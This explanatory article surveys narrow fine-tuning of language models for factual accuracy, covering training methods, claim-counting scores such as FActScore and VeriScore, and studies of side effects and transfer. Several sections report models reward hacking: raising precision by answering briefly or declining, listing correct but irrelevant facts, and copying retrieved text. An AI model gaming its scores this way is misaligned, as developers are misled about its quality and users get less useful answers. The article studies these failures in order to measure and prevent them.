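# Narrow fine-tuning outside its target: side effects, measurement and documentation

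## What narrow fine-tuning is and what lies outside its target

Fine-tuning is the further training of a machine-learning model on a smaller, more specific set of data. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, normally fine-tune a model several times before releasing it as an assistant. They or their customers may then fine-tune it again to add or correct one behaviour. Narrow fine-tuning is further training on a small range of inputs or for one defined behaviour, such as getting facts right or refusing dangerous requests. Users can type in whatever they like, and much of it looks nothing like the training data. Good results on the inputs the developer had in mind therefore do not show how the training affected the model's answers to other inputs.

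### Pretraining and fine-tuning

In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training that comes after this stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, a deadline in a law on internet gambling and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model of the same size, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

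Both models contained the fact, and fine-tuning changed the text they produced around it. Lambert thinks this is broadly how lighter fine-tuning works, drawing out abilities the model gained in pretraining. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) supports this view, reporting that fine-tuning the company's early InstructGPT models took less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, which left limited room to teach them anything new. Lambert thinks the description fits the largest current models less well, because reinforcement learning takes a growing share of their compute. It is a reasonable first approximation for narrow fine-tuning, which is light almost by definition. It also implies a risk of side effects, because the developer is adjusting a network that already produces everything else the model does.

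The starting model is the model as it was just before the fine-tuning in question. It can be a base model, but in narrow fine-tuning it is more often a finished assistant.

### How developers fine-tune a model

*WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting which texts went into this stage of training, lists supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning as the key current methods. The methods differ mainly in what the developer has to supply.

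In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts, gets people or another model to write good responses, and trains the model to reproduce those responses token by token, with the same prediction objective as in pretraining. For a model that writes biographies, the data would be a set of requests, each paired with a carefully checked biography. These examples show the model what to write but not what to avoid.

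Preference training uses comparisons, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Developers used to train a separate model on these labels first, to predict people's preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that they could skip this step. Its method, DPO, raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one. It measures both changes against a frozen reference copy, usually the starting model, so training depends on how far the gap between the two answers has widened since it began. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round affect the weights most, and a single setting controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. The developer fixes the pairs in advance. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out that the model therefore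 writes no new answers during DPO, which saves work. However, DPO does not directly correct bad habits that are absent from the pairs.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a set of prompts, a grader scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The grader can be a program that checks a sum, or an LLM judge, meaning a language model that grades another model's responses. It can also be a reward model, a network trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which one they would prefer. Training with this kind of reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the model drifts away from the one they started with. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model from straying too far from the range of text on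 which the reward model is accurate, and it also keeps the answers varied.

The choice of fine-tuning method depends partly on what a developer can write down. OpenAI's customer guide, *Model optimization*, recommends SFT for tasks such as producing a fixed output format, DPO for tone and style, and reinforcement learning for specialist tasks where experts agree on the right answer. OpenAI is phasing out the self-serve fine-tuning that the guide describes. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on January 6, 2027. Models already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires their base models.

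Any of these methods can either update all of a model's weights or leave them frozen and train only pairs of small "low-rank" matrices, as *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed. The product of each pair is a correction to the weights, and the same correction applies to every input. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. A developer can merge the small matrices into the model after training or swap them for another set.

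### The behaviour, the criterion and the score

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to write accurate biographies. This wish is loosely defined. Readers should be able to trust the text and, presumably, should want to read it. The target criterion is a written definition that makes the wish precise, such as "every checkable claim in a biography of a real person has support in a reliable source". The training score is the measurable quantity that training increases. Here it might be factual precision, the share of a response's checkable claims that evidence supports, which an automatic checker estimates using Wikipedia. SFT doesn't compute an accuracy score and uses resemblance to the example answers instead.

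People often use one word, "accuracy" or "factuality", for all of these. Social scientists have more practice keeping them apart because they measure things, such as ideology, that nobody can observe directly. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply a social science measurement scheme to generative AI. It starts with a background concept, which includes all the meanings people attach to it, and moves to an explicit definition that selects among those meanings, then to the instruments that measure it and the resulting measurements. People can then dispute whether the definition captures what matters, which requires no technical training, or accept the definition and dispute whether the instrument measures it.

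If the fine-tuned model starts writing two-sentence biographies, the checker may be working perfectly, and the fault lies in a definition that left out length and coverage. The checker has failed, though the definition is fine, if the model repeats a false claim and scores well because Wikipedia contains the same mistake. A developer whose only term is "accuracy" will find it hard to tell whether to fix the definition or the checker.

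Of the three, the score deserves the most suspicion because it is the only one that training acts on. Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective". In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) describe a résumé-screening tool at Amazon that relied on a poor proxy. The company wanted to find strong candidates, but the tool learned from the résumés of past hires. In effect, it rated resemblance to those hires, and it gave lower marks to résumés with phrases like "women's chess club captain". Engineers noticed after several months. The proxy had failed on ordinary résumés, which the tool was built to screen.

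### What counts as outside

Once the biography model is released, a user might ask it whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner. The task is still roughly factual prose, but the topic is new. A supported claim means the same thing in medicine as in biography, so the developer can at least use the same measure. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), an early experiment in training models to get facts right, used these same two subjects. Its training data covered 296 well-known people and 150 common medical conditions, which shows how narrow such data can be.

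Whether the ibuprofen question lies outside the criterion depends on the criterion's wording. The question falls under "Answers should be factually correct" but not under the definition about biographies of real people. The model learns from the training data, which could be identical in both cases. A developer who sets a broad criterion but trains on narrow data is hoping that the behaviour will spread, and still has to test whether it does.

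Another user asks for a poem about Mary Wollstonecraft, the eighteenth-century writer. The topic is familiar, but the kind of task is new. A poem contains few checkable claims, so a score that counts supported claims will produce an odd result or none.

Answering a question with a false premise is a less obvious case of a new task. "How did Mary Wollstonecraft get the idea for *Frankenstein*?" resembles a request for biography, but a good reply has to reject the premise, because her daughter, Mary Shelley, wrote the novel. Requests for short biographies don't require that. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024), a study of factuality training, also separates the two. It treats biographies as in-domain, meaning inputs of the kind in the fine-tuning data, and false-premise questions as out-of-domain, along with open-ended queries on many topics and short questions about particular entities.

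Researchers call generalisation to a new topic cross-domain and generalisation to a new kind of task cross-task. In the literature that *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) reviewed, cross-domain studies were the largest group, at more than 30% of the total, and cross-task studies came third. So a developer who reads that a trained behaviour "generalises" may want to check which of the two the researchers tested.

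Even when a request is in-domain, the fine-tuning criterion can leave out qualities that make the answer helpful. For example, a biography of Wollstonecraft can consist entirely of supported claims and still be useless because it has too little detail or is mostly about her sisters. The 2023 factuality experiment used another language model, GPT-3.5, to check whether each fact in an answer was relevant to the question. Without a check like this, results on the developer's own test set will look successful, because the test set contains the right inputs but doesn't measure whether the answers are helpful.

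### What can happen there

On an out-of-domain input, the trained behaviour may carry over (called transfer), carry over in a distorted form, or not carry over at all. The table illustrates this with invented answers for the biography model.

| Request | Transfer | No transfer | Distorted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is ibuprofen safe with a blood thinner? | Claims have support as often as in the biographies | Errors are as common as before the training | A few safe, true remarks, without the warning the patient needs |
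| A poem about Wollstonecraft | Any facts in the poem are right | The poem takes the same liberties as before | Verse that reads like an encyclopedia entry |
| How did Wollstonecraft get the idea for *Frankenstein*? | The reply corrects the premise | The reply accepts the premise, as before | Accurate details of her life, arranged to fit the false premise |

A lack of transfer is not always a failure, since many developers would be happy for their model's poems to stay the same. The words "as before" matter in every row because only a comparison with the starting model can distinguish a benefit that did not spread from a loss caused by training. If the starting model corrected the mistake in the *Frankenstein* question and the fine-tuned model accepts it, the training has removed a useful behavior.

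Training may also improve or worsen behaviours that the criterion does not cover, or leave them unchanged. Any such improvement or decline is a side effect. For example, the biography model might become better at admitting ignorance, or worse at French. Emergent misalignment is an extreme case, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model broadly harmful.

OpenAI saw side effects early, with InstructGPT. It fine-tuned GPT-3 on people's demonstrations and rankings of answers, mostly to prompts from its own customers. This was not narrow training, since the prompts ranged from brainstorming to summaries. Even so, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including the reading-comprehension sets SQuAD and DROP and translation from French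 to English. They called this an "alignment tax". Mixing some pretraining text into the reinforcement learning recovered much of the loss without making raters like the answers less, though the model still scored below GPT-3 on those three tests. A stronger penalty for drift did not work as well.

InstructGPT also produced most of the other outcomes. It could follow instructions about code and instructions in French, although more than 96% of its fine-tuning data was in English. This suggests transfer, although Ouyang and colleagues chose the example prompts by hand and did not measure how often it happened. On tests of social bias, the model was no better than GPT-3. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. The researchers suspected that the training prompts had included too few false premises for the model to learn to spot them. When asked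 what happens to a pumpkin when a cannonball hits it, the model hedged at length. The researchers had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, and they suspected that labellers had therefore favoured hedged answers and that the reward model had learned this preference.

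## How factuality becomes a training score, and what the score leaves out

Factuality scores for longer texts usually split a response into claims and count how many have support. A single true-or-false grade would lose most of the information about, for example, a biography with twenty-five correct facts out of thirty. Counting claims works reasonably well for comparing models that write similar answers. However, a model trained to increase the score can also do so by writing a different kind of answer, and much of the research since 2023 has tried to prevent unwanted changes of this kind.

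### Counting supported claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out the basic procedure. First, a language model breaks the response into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each. The sentence "Mary Wollstonecraft was an English writer who founded a school in Newington Green" contains three: she was English, she was a writer, and she founded that school. A search then retrieves passages from a trusted source, which for biographies is Wikipedia. Finally a judge, either a person or another language model, decides whether the source supports each fact. The response's score is its factual precision:

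precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

A model's overall FActScore is the average precision of its responses, excluding prompts it declined to answer. ChatGPT scored 58% on biographies in 2023, and the 14% of requests it declined did not lower its score.

Counting facts is fairer than counting sentences, because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. But every fact carries the same weight, so Wollstonecraft's year of birth counts as much as her authorship of *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*.

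Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built automatic checkers. The best one for each model they tested came within two percentage points of the human score. Both scores are averages, so a checker's mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Averages are enough for ranking models, but training uses each answer's score. If the checker wrongly accepts a claim, training makes similar claims more likely.

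*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) adapted the procedure to texts less dense with facts. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and ignores advice, opinions and fiction. It found about two claims per sentence in biographies and 0.03 in stories by GPT-4. It then searches Google for each claim, and a language model compares the claim with up to ten search results.

An unsupported claim may still be true. When annotators checked 320 claims against search results, they found support for 55% and a contradiction for fewer than 3%. The results didn't settle the rest, which VeriScore counts as unsupported. One of these was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. It may well be true, but no search result mentioned the two things together. Song and colleagues noticed that the supported claims they examined resembled encyclopedia sentences. Training on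 this score would tend to discourage claims about causes and connections, even correct ones, because they are hard to look up.

### One safe sentence against a full biography

Suppose one model answers a request for a biography with "Mary Wollstonecraft was a writer" and stops, while another makes 30 claims, 28 of which have support. The first answer has higher precision, the share of claims that have support (100% against 93%), but is much less useful. Min and colleagues found that precision fell towards the end of a biography and for less famous people, so a model can raise its score by stopping early or declining the hard requests.

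The score leaves out recall, the share of the facts belonging in a good answer that the response contains. Recall is harder to compute because someone has to decide which facts belong. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that mentions her exclusion from the line of succession but never explains how she became queen. They left recall for later work and advised developers to report the share of declined requests and the average number of facts per response alongside the score.

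VeriScore roughly estimates recall using K, the median number of claims in the tested models' answers to each kind of prompt. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1. The final score, F1, is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either precision or recall is low. K was 26 for biographies, so the safe sentence would score 0.07 and the full biography 0.97.

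That ranking is sensible, but any 26 supported claims earn full recall, whether or not they answer the question. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the score favours long answers where a short one would do. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses *VeriScore* as its main measure, with GPT-5 checking the claims.

### From scores to preference pairs

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, the 2023 experiment on biographies and medical questions, turned claim scores into training data for DPO. The researchers sampled ten biographies of each person from the model, scored them with FActScore and compared every possible pair. The higher-scoring biography in each pair became the preferred answer. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set produced up to 13,320 pairs without human labelling.

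The researchers also tried scoring claims without a reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as which instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and a small Llama model answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers that agreed with the most common one, on the theory that a model's answers are more likely to be correct when they are consistent.

The trained model's factual error rate was 58% lower than that of Meta's Llama-2-chat on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. When trained with the Wikipedia-based score, the model wrote more correct statements and fewer incorrect ones than it had after supervised fine-tuning. So higher precision does not always come from saying less, at least when the training pairs are fixed in advance.

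Training a model on biographies more accurate than its own can make it less factual. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2 7B write biographies, which had a FActScore of 39% unaided and 55% with a search tool. They then used DPO to favour the search-based biographies over the unaided ones, and the resulting model scored only 24%. Training on pairs of its own unaided biographies, sorted by FActScore, gave 42%. Lin and colleagues think that training on facts a model doesn't know encourages it to state unfamiliar things in general.

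Researchers tested how factuality training affects answers to ordinary requests. They trained one copy of a fine-tuned Llama-2 70B on preferences about following instructions and another only on factuality pairs. The factuality copy had the higher FActScore on biographies, 47% against 42%, but a GPT-4 judge preferred its answers to 805 general instructions only 41% of the time.

Lin and colleagues say that factuality training degrades instruction following, which is true relative to the other copy. But the starting model did worse than both copies, winning 27% of comparisons against the same opponent. The factuality copy had therefore probably improved at following instructions, though by less than it could have. However, it wrote slightly fewer correct facts per biography than the starting model, 19.8 against 21.1.

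To fix this, the researchers scored factuality and instruction following separately and trained on both kinds of pairs. They created factuality pairs only for requests that call for facts, and dropped pairs in which one answer followed the instructions much better than the other. Together with a change to the supervised stage, this gave a FActScore of 48% and a win rate of 51%. Training for accuracy no longer made the model less helpful, but the factuality score still measured only precision.

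Some later work does not count claims. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) gave each whole answer a yes/no factuality label. Where people or a judge model had preferred a false answer to a true one, the researchers reversed the preference before training. On Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the share of answers with noticeable errors fell from 42% to 8%, with a slight loss of helpfulness. On Google's small Gemma-2-2B, the share rose from 10% to 12%. GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so part of the improvement may be closer agreement with its judgments.

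### A reward with three parts

Reinforcement learning gives a model many more chances than DPO's fixed pairs to reward hack, which means finding answers that score well for bad reasons. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* when they used claim-based scores to train a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers.

Chen and colleagues warn that a precision reward favours short answers, because one correct fact is much easier to produce than fifty. Rewarding the number of correct facts creates another problem, because the facts may not be relevant to the question. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", an early model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then offered to "provide more information on immigration law" and listed many correct facts about the subject.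 The answer was both precise and detailed, but it gave the user almost no information about Wildes. In the extreme case, they point out, a model could answer every question with the same accurate Wikipedia article.

Their reward has three parts:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · [1 if preferred to the reference answer, otherwise 0]

F is the number of supported claims and T the number of all claims, both from VeriScore. The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second term rewards detail, and its logarithm makes each further fact add less than the one before. The third term adds a bonus if a language model judges the answer better than one written by the starting model. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

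Suppose the judge prefers the Wollstonecraft biography, with 28 of its 30 claims supported, to the reference answer. The judge does not prefer an evasive answer that says little is known about her and then makes 24 correct claims about eighteenth-century publishing. With λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1 and the natural logarithm, the rewards are as follows.

| | Biography | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Precision part, F/(T + 1) | 28/31 = 0.903 | 24/25 = 0.960 |
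| Detail part, 0.01 · log(1 + F) | 0.034 | 0.032 |
| Relevance part | 0.100 | 0 |
| Reward | 1.037 | 0.992 |

The evasive answer has higher precision, but the relevance bonus gives the biography the higher reward. The bonus is small, so if two more of the biography's claims lacked support, its reward would fall to 0.972, below the evasive answer's. Adding 1 to the denominator also helps, because a single safe claim then earns 1/2 instead of full marks.

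Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on examples of careful reasoning about facts, choosing the most precise of ten sampled responses to each prompt. They then used a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. To score answers fast enough for this training, they cut VeriScore's checking time from about two minutes per response to under five seconds.

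They tested the results on six benchmarks. LongFact prompts call for several paragraphs on a specific concept or object, while FAVA and AlpacaFact contain more varied requests for information. Biography uses 183 people from the FActScore study. Factory-Hard and FactBench-Hard contain prompts that are especially difficult for models. The table gives averages over all six. The last column is the share of comparisons in which a GPT-4o judge preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

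| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50% by definition |
| Supervised only | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO, precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
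| GRPO, all three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| GRPO, all three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The main result is a gain of 23.1 percentage points in precision, with 23% more supported claims per answer. The model that achieved it was trained on precision and relevance, with the weight on detail, λ, set to zero. Adding the detail reward at a low weight increased detail by 13%, but precision fell by one point and the win rate fell slightly. At the higher weight, the win rate fell below 50%.

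The model trained with a reward for precision and detail, but not relevance, had the highest precision and the lowest win rate in the judge's comparisons. Chen and colleagues found that its answers contained more general statements, which were correct but less relevant to the question. A developer who looked only at VeriScore's output would have picked this model.

The evidence that models learn to write less is weaker here. When precision was the only reward, the number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 30.0, possibly because the 1 added to the denominator already penalises very short answers.

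The relevance bonus prevented most of the evasion, though unevenly across benchmarks. The main model's win rate was 65% on LongFact and 47% on Factory-Hard, and it averaged 52% on the five benchmarks other than LongFact. LongFact's non-test prompts had served as examples for writing the training prompts. VeriScore supplied both the reward and the final measure, although different models did the checking, and the researchers had no human fact-checkers. The judge gives one verdict on the whole answer, so it can penalise the reply about Leon Wildes but doesn't identify which facts the answer should have included.

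### Listing what an answer should contain

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, found that answers shrank much more under a stricter reward. Their "grounding" reward is 1 if a supplied document or general knowledge supports every factual sentence, and 0 otherwise. A long answer with one unsupported sentence therefore gets the same score as a complete fabrication. In early runs with a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, answers became much shorter within a few training steps, and the researchers had to add a penalty for very short ones.

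After training, the DeepSeek model wrote 8.6 factual sentences per answer, down from 19.4. The share of its answers that were fully supported rose from 21% to 51%, but its score for covering the expected content fell from 0.36 to 0.16.

Wang and colleagues measured that coverage with a checklist for each question. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each drafted one, and a third model merged the drafts into at most 25 points, marked as required or optional. For Wollstonecraft, *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* would presumably be required and her travels in Scandinavia optional. The required points are worth 0.8 in total, and the optional ones can add up to 0.2 more, but only if the answer covers every required point. An answer with three of four required points scores 0.6, however many optional points it includes.

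Using the rubric as the only reward produced long answers with poor support. The DeepSeek model wrote 34.5 factual sentences per answer, and only 15% of its answers had full support. The best compromise was a weighted sum:

reward = 0.5 · grounding + 0.4 · rubric coverage + 0.1 · relevance

Under this reward, one unsupported sentence lowers the answer's score by half a point, but the answer keeps its points for coverage. After training, 38% of the DeepSeek model's answers were fully supported and coverage was 0.46, both better than before. The trained model also did slightly better than the starting model on creative writing, where training on the grounding reward alone had worsened performance.

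Wang and colleagues present the rubric as an improvement on Chen and colleagues' reward, but they did not test that reward directly. In their comparison, they replaced its graded precision with their own all-or-nothing grounding term, which probably caused much of the shrinking.

A rubric makes missing content explicit, but it is only as good as its list of what an answer should include. Most answers still contained at least one unsupported sentence. When Alibaba's Qwen3-4B wrote biographies from memory, the share that were fully supported fell from about 10% to under 1% after training with each reward the researchers tried. The researchers attribute the low scores to small models containing little information about the people, but that does not explain why training lowered the scores.

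A checklist written by stronger models may also include facts that the trained model does not know, and the FLAME experiments suggest this is risky. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoid this by building the checklist from the starting model's own answers. They sample eight answers to each question and keep important claims that Wikipedia supports. Training then rewards the model for including those facts, alongside separate checks on accuracy. The checklist therefore contains only facts the starting model has shown it can state, but it omits any important fact that never appears in the eight samples.

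### Copying from the source

Many assistants search for documents and answer from what they find. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied a common reward for this task, the share of an answer's sentences that the retrieved passages support. Copied sentences are supported almost automatically. Suppose that 98% of copied sentences and 90% of the model's own sentences are supported. On average, an answer written entirely in the model's own sentences would score 90%, and one with half its sentences copied would score 94%, even though the model had become no more reliable at writing its own.

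Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward, first without extra measures and then with two common defences: a penalty for drifting from the starting model and a penalty for copying. "Empty" sentences in the table are those that need no evidence beyond the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

| Training | Supported sentences | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Questions declined |
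|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 87% | 39% | 74 | 22% | 6% |
| Support reward | 99% | 73% | 14 | 18% | 0% |
| With drift penalty | 92% | 39% | 60 | 29% | 15% |
| With copying penalty | 92% | 12% | 37 | 67% | 65% |

After plain training, the reward was nearly perfect, but only 28% of responses contained the expected short answer, down from 45%. The drift penalty stopped the extra copying and more than doubled the share of questions the model declined to answer. With the copying penalty, the model declined to answer most questions.

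Pham and colleagues score each sentence separately. A sentence gets credit only if the passages support it, the question alone does not, and less than half of it consists of word-for-word matches of at least five words. Ordinary GRPO reinforces every sentence in an above-average answer, including copied ones. Their version compares each sentence with all the others sampled for the same question, so a sentence without credit is never reinforced.

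Across four models and five sets of questions, the error rate among sentences the models wrote themselves fell by 38% in the median case, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Human annotators confirmed a smaller improvement on one set, where unsupported sentences fell from 33% to 25%. Two judge models rated the answers about equal to the starting model's overall, and higher than those from any of the alternatives.

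A close paraphrase still counts as the model's own writing, although the trained models produced fewer near-copies in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The method does not reward declining to answer, so the models declined less often after training, including on questions that the passages did not answer. On those questions, the judge preferred the starting model's decision to decline.

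## Whether factuality training carries over to new topics and question types

A developer who trains a model on biographies usually hopes that it will become more accurate about other things too. Two studies tested this and reached different conclusions. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) reported that after factuality training on biographies, factuality on other kinds of question rose only slightly or fell. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reported that models trained on one subject became more factual on others. The results conflict less than the conclusions do, because the researchers asked different kinds of question and scored the answers differently.

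### From biographies to other questions

The 2024 experiment used two Meta models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each model, the researchers made about 2,700 preference pairs from biographies it had written, ranked by FActScore as in the 2023 factuality experiment. They trained the models on these pairs with DPO and four related algorithms (IPO, KTO, CPO and RSO). The five algorithms differ in the formula that turns a pair into a change in the weights.

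They then tested the models on 44 new biographies, 100 open-ended requests, 986 false-premise questions and 946 short-answer questions, such as which languages the actress Mila Kunis spoke as a child. The first two rows of the table give factual precision, and the next two give the share of correct answers. The "after" columns show the range across the five algorithms.

| Test | Llama-2 before | Llama-2 after | Llama-3 before | Llama-3 after |
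|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 82.1% | 82.9–89.2% | 86.4% | 82.8–91.9% |
| Open-ended requests | 60.4% | 61.3–64.3% | 69.1% | 68.1–72.3% |
| False premises | 23.0% | 34.5–44.0% | 82.9% | 47.3–85.8% |
| Short answers | 68.1% | 60.9–67.4% | 74.3% | 56.2–74.0% |
| Average of the four | 58.4% | 62.3–63.4% | 78.2% | 69.7–73.8% |

The largest drop the paper reports is 8.47 percentage points, in Llama-3's average score under RSO. That average includes biographies, which improved. On false premises alone, the same model's score fell by almost 36 points. Llama-2 improved on false premises under every algorithm, though it started very low. Open-ended answers improved in nine of the ten runs, by four points at most, and short answers got worse in all ten.

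When the researchers trained Llama-2 on more biography pairs, its precision on biographies and open-ended requests soon levelled off, while its accuracy on short questions fell sharply.

### Too little change, or the wrong kind

The researchers considered two explanations. One, which they call under-alignment, is that training barely changes the model's behaviour outside biographies. The other, over-alignment, is that the model picks up an accidental feature of the preferred biographies, such as vague praise, and reproduces it where it does not belong. A developer would address under-alignment with a stronger training signal and over-alignment with cleaner preference pairs.

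To tell them apart, the researchers counted "shifted" tokens. They had the trained model write an answer, then gave the starting model the same prompt and the answer up to each token. A token counted as shifted if the starting model ranked it lower than the trained model did. An answer with few shifted tokens is close to what the starting model would have written. For Llama-2, shifted tokens were about three times as common in biographies as in answers to open-ended requests, so the researchers concluded that the problem was under-alignment.

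Under-alignment is a reasonable explanation for Llama-2's open-ended answers, whose precision hardly moved. But the researchers did not count shifted tokens for false-premise or short questions, or for Llama-3 at all. Under-alignment can't explain the worst result in the study, because a model whose accuracy drops from 83% to 47% has changed its behaviour. A token count also doesn't measure how much each change matters. Changing "No" to "Yes" at the start of a reply shifts only one token but can reverse the answer.

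Their remedy, APEFT, adds training pairs about single facts. ChatGPT splits the biographies into short statements, and the model judges each statement true or false several times. The researchers keep the statements it judges correctly only some of the time, on the theory that the model partly knows these facts. A correct and an incorrect judgment of the same statement then form a preference pair. This produced 2,063 extra pairs for each model.

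The paper reports an average gain of 3.45 points without naming the baseline. Calculated from its published scores, the gain is about 3.4 points over the untrained models and 4.1 over ordinary preference training. Llama-3 benefited most. Under CPO, for example, its accuracy on false premises was 92%, against 60% with biography pairs alone. However, the extra pairs lowered Llama-3's precision on open-ended requests in all five runs.

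The researchers think the added pairs make the model more aware of individual facts. Practice with a similar task may also be part of the explanation, because judging whether a statement is true is close to spotting a false premise. A control experiment supports this. When the researchers instead added pairs made from ordinary trivia questions, accuracy on short questions rose in all ten runs, but accuracy on false premises fell in all ten. Trivia questions always have an answer, so they may train a model to supply one. Practice can't fully explain the results, though, because APEFT's true-or-false pairs improved Llama-2 on false premises in only two of five runs.

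### From one subject to another

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* varied the subject while keeping the task fairly constant. The three subjects were biographies, plots of books and films, and explanations of medical terms, each of which called for a descriptive answer about one named thing. The researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat on one subject and tested them on the other two.

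The training answers came from the models themselves. Each model wrote ten answers per prompt, a second model split them into claims, a filter removed some claims, and a third model joined the rest into a paragraph. If no claims were left, the training answer was an apology for not knowing.

The researchers compared two filters. The external one kept claims that the matching Wikipedia text supported. The internal one used a probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers inside the network as it processes a claim to predict whether the claim has support. The researchers describe claims that pass as ones the model believes. The probe still needs some outside information because it learns from claims the external checker labelled, although these concern different people, plots and terms from those it filters.

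Only 86% of the claims the internal filter kept in Mistral's biographies had support, compared with 100% by definition for the external filter. Even so, Mistral's precision on new biographies rose from 30% to 77% after training on the internally filtered data, and to 70% after training on the externally filtered data.

The next table shows how training carried over to other subjects with the internal filter. "Claims" is the average number per answer, excluding requests the model declined.

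| Tested on | Trained on | Mistral precision | Claims | Declined | Llama-2 precision | Claims | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Nothing further | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% | 31.6% | 78.1 | 0% |
| Biographies | Plots | 68.6% | 13.7 | 44.5% | 55.2% | 10.9 | 44.6% |
| Biographies | Medical terms | 56.8% | 9.3 | 3.1% | 49.2% | 9.5 | 32.4% |
| Plots | Nothing further | 13.6% | 10.0 | 0% | 47.4% | 21.1 | 0% |
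| Plots | Biographies | 59.7% | 10.0 | 2.5% | 53.2% | 12.8 | 0.5% |
| Plots | Medical terms | 54.1% | 10.3 | 0.7% | 46.4% | 9.1 | 14.7% |
| Medical terms | Nothing further | 34.6% | 66.4 | 0% | 33.2% | 68.3 | 0% |
| Medical terms | Biographies | 53.6% | 23.9 | 0% | 49.2% | 28.2 | 0% |
| Medical terms | Plots | 52.0% | 18.8 | 0.7% | 45.2% | 22.9 | 0.4% |

Across both filters, precision rose in 22 of 24 comparisons. It fell in the two where Llama-2 trained on medical terms and then summarised plots, from 47.4% to 46.4% with the internal filter and to 38.2% with the external one. The paper's summary omits both results and concludes that each filter increases factuality across subjects. The first drop is well within the variation between training runs, but the second is not. The model trained with the external filter was less precise even though it declined 36% of requests and made only about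 8 claims per answer, down from 21. The cause may be the size of the training set rather than its subject, since the medical set was by far the smallest, with 500 terms against 7,207 people.

Precision alone hides how much the answers shrank. Take Mistral's biographies after training on plots, where precision more than doubled. Multiplying claims by precision and by the share of requests answered gives the average yield of a request:

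- before: 63.1 × 0.296 × 0.988 ≈ 18 correct claims, and about 44 false ones
- after: 13.7 × 0.686 × 0.555 ≈ 5 correct claims, and about 2 false ones

These figures are approximate because they are products of averages, and "false" includes claims that Wikipedia does not mention. The trained model is much better for a reader who wants to avoid errors, but it gives someone who wants to learn about the person less than a third of the correct information, and nothing for almost half the requests.

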